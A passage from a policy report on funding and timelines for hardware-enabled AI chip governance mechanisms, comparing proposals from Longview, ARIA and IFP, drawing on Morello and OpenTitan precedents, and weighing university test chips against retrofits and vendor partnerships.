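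| ARIA, the UK's advanced research agency | No figure found | Three-part study of guarantee processors | Reports dated April 2025 |
| Institute for Progress, a US think tank | About $30 million proposed | Three-year development programme | No funder found |

A search also found no figure for governance hardware from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropic grant-maker active in AI safety.

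Longview asked for mechanisms that could be in use within one to five years. It gave priority to those that work through firmware updates or additions to existing chips, and it strongly preferred licensing mechanisms that are compatible with current NVIDIA hardware. The call also covered limits on how fast data can leave a server, to stop theft of model weights, and the use of power sensors to infer what a chip is doing.

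Longview wanted location checks to be accurate to roughly 100 to 500 km, and suggested that the prototype's developers could aim for replies in under 5 milliseconds. By the speed-of-light calculation used earlier, a 5-millisecond reply proves only that the chip is within 750 km. Guaranteeing 500 km would require a reply within 3.3 milliseconds.

Longview was also considering an initial grant of $2 million to $10 million for a dedicated organisation that would produce working guarantee processors in two to three years. ARIA commissioned the reports on how such processors might work, the last of which is *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025). In the talk *flexHEG* (2025), Dalrymple, known as davidad, explains that the original design kept the processor on a separate die because the team expected to demonstrate it with a current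 NVIDIA chip. In later accelerators, he would put it on the same die as the accelerator.

The Institute for Progress (IFP) wants one coordinated programme, modelled on DARPA's or run by a dedicated non-profit. The programme would aim to build a prototype that works in realistic conditions (technology readiness level 5 or 6), which industry would then turn into a product. IFP thinks ordinary academic grants would produce slow, scattered work with little relevance to frontier hardware.

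These sums are small compared with the cost of developing a new accelerator chip. IFP's $30 million is less than the UK paid towards Morello, and Longview's entire call would not cover a 7 nm mask set. They can fund designs, test chips and devices outside the accelerator, but an accelerator maker would have to pay to integrate a feature into its chip or find a government willing to pay.

### How long would it take?

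CNAS estimates that the technical work would take leading firms 18 months to four years. According to Ansari, the same study estimates a further four years before enough chips in use have the feature. An accelerator maker that started in October 2026 would have the technology ready between April 2028 and October 2030, and wide coverage would come between 2032 and 2034.

Morello makes the short end of the range look possible for a prototype. Arm delivered the boards a little over two years after the funding announcement, even with an agreed nine-month delay for the pandemic. But Arm had already worked with the researchers for five years, and the boards were not a product.

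OpenTitan is a better guide to a security product. It took more than six years to get from its public launch in November 2019 to the first Chromebooks that used it, even though Google wanted the chip and was paying for it. RTL freeze to shipping took 33 months of that. An accelerator maker would start with more staff and many of the security functions, but would also have to protect the feature from the chip's owner. A feature meant to resist a state therefore seems more likely to take four years than 18 months, and it could take longer.

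Weaker features could arrive sooner. According to Forecasting AI Futures, the CNAS study describes three levels of protection. One of them, firmware updates, could be ready in months but would not provide strong security. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding a block to every leading accelerator would take one to four years, which is close to CNAS's range.

### More academic tapeouts, or vendors and retrofits?

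A funder with €10 million could pay for about 175 small university chips at 65 nm, at €57,000 each for staff and silicon. The projects would train people in both chip design and verification, a combination few people have. UKRI counts 54 master's and doctoral degrees from the British CHERI programme, against a target of 30. Other laboratories could attack the chips and publish what they found, as happened with Raspberry Pi's RP2350.

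The two precedents give this plan only limited support. Watson and colleagues describe no university test chip between CHERI's FPGA prototype and Morello, and OpenTitan's partners went from FPGA work to samples made with a commercial manufacturer. In both cases, a chip company's commitment mattered more than a university test chip. But CHERI is digital logic, which an FPGA tests well, while a tamper sensor, a random number generator or a circuit that erases keys needs real silicon much earlier.

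The same €10 million could instead go to retrofits, such as a network tap or an enclosure for existing servers, and to work with an accelerator maker. Vendor firmware could be installed on accelerators already in data centres, whereas a new hardware block could only be built into future models. CNAS also expects companies to do most of the development, because the mechanisms have to work on commercial chips, but thinks academic and commercial laboratories could develop the enclosures.

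Retrofits have weaker security, and a grant cannot make a vendor cooperate. Longview doubts that any hardware mechanism can stop a state that is willing to tamper openly, and hopes to deter states that fear being caught. An agreement that had to keep working after a state openly broke it would still need circuits inside the accelerator.

Most of the money should go to retrofits and vendor partnerships, because they could produce something usable while a new accelerator was still in design. A tenth of the fund would still pay for about 17 small chips. Those chips should address questions that an FPGA can't answer, preferably where a vendor has agreed to use the results. Funders should also require enough spare copies for other laboratories to attack.

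This division depends on at least one vendor agreeing to sign new firmware or disclose how its chip connects to a governance block. If none did, vendor work could not reach a product, and the money would be better spent on devices outside the accelerator. Some of those devices can use an old-node university chip as the final part.
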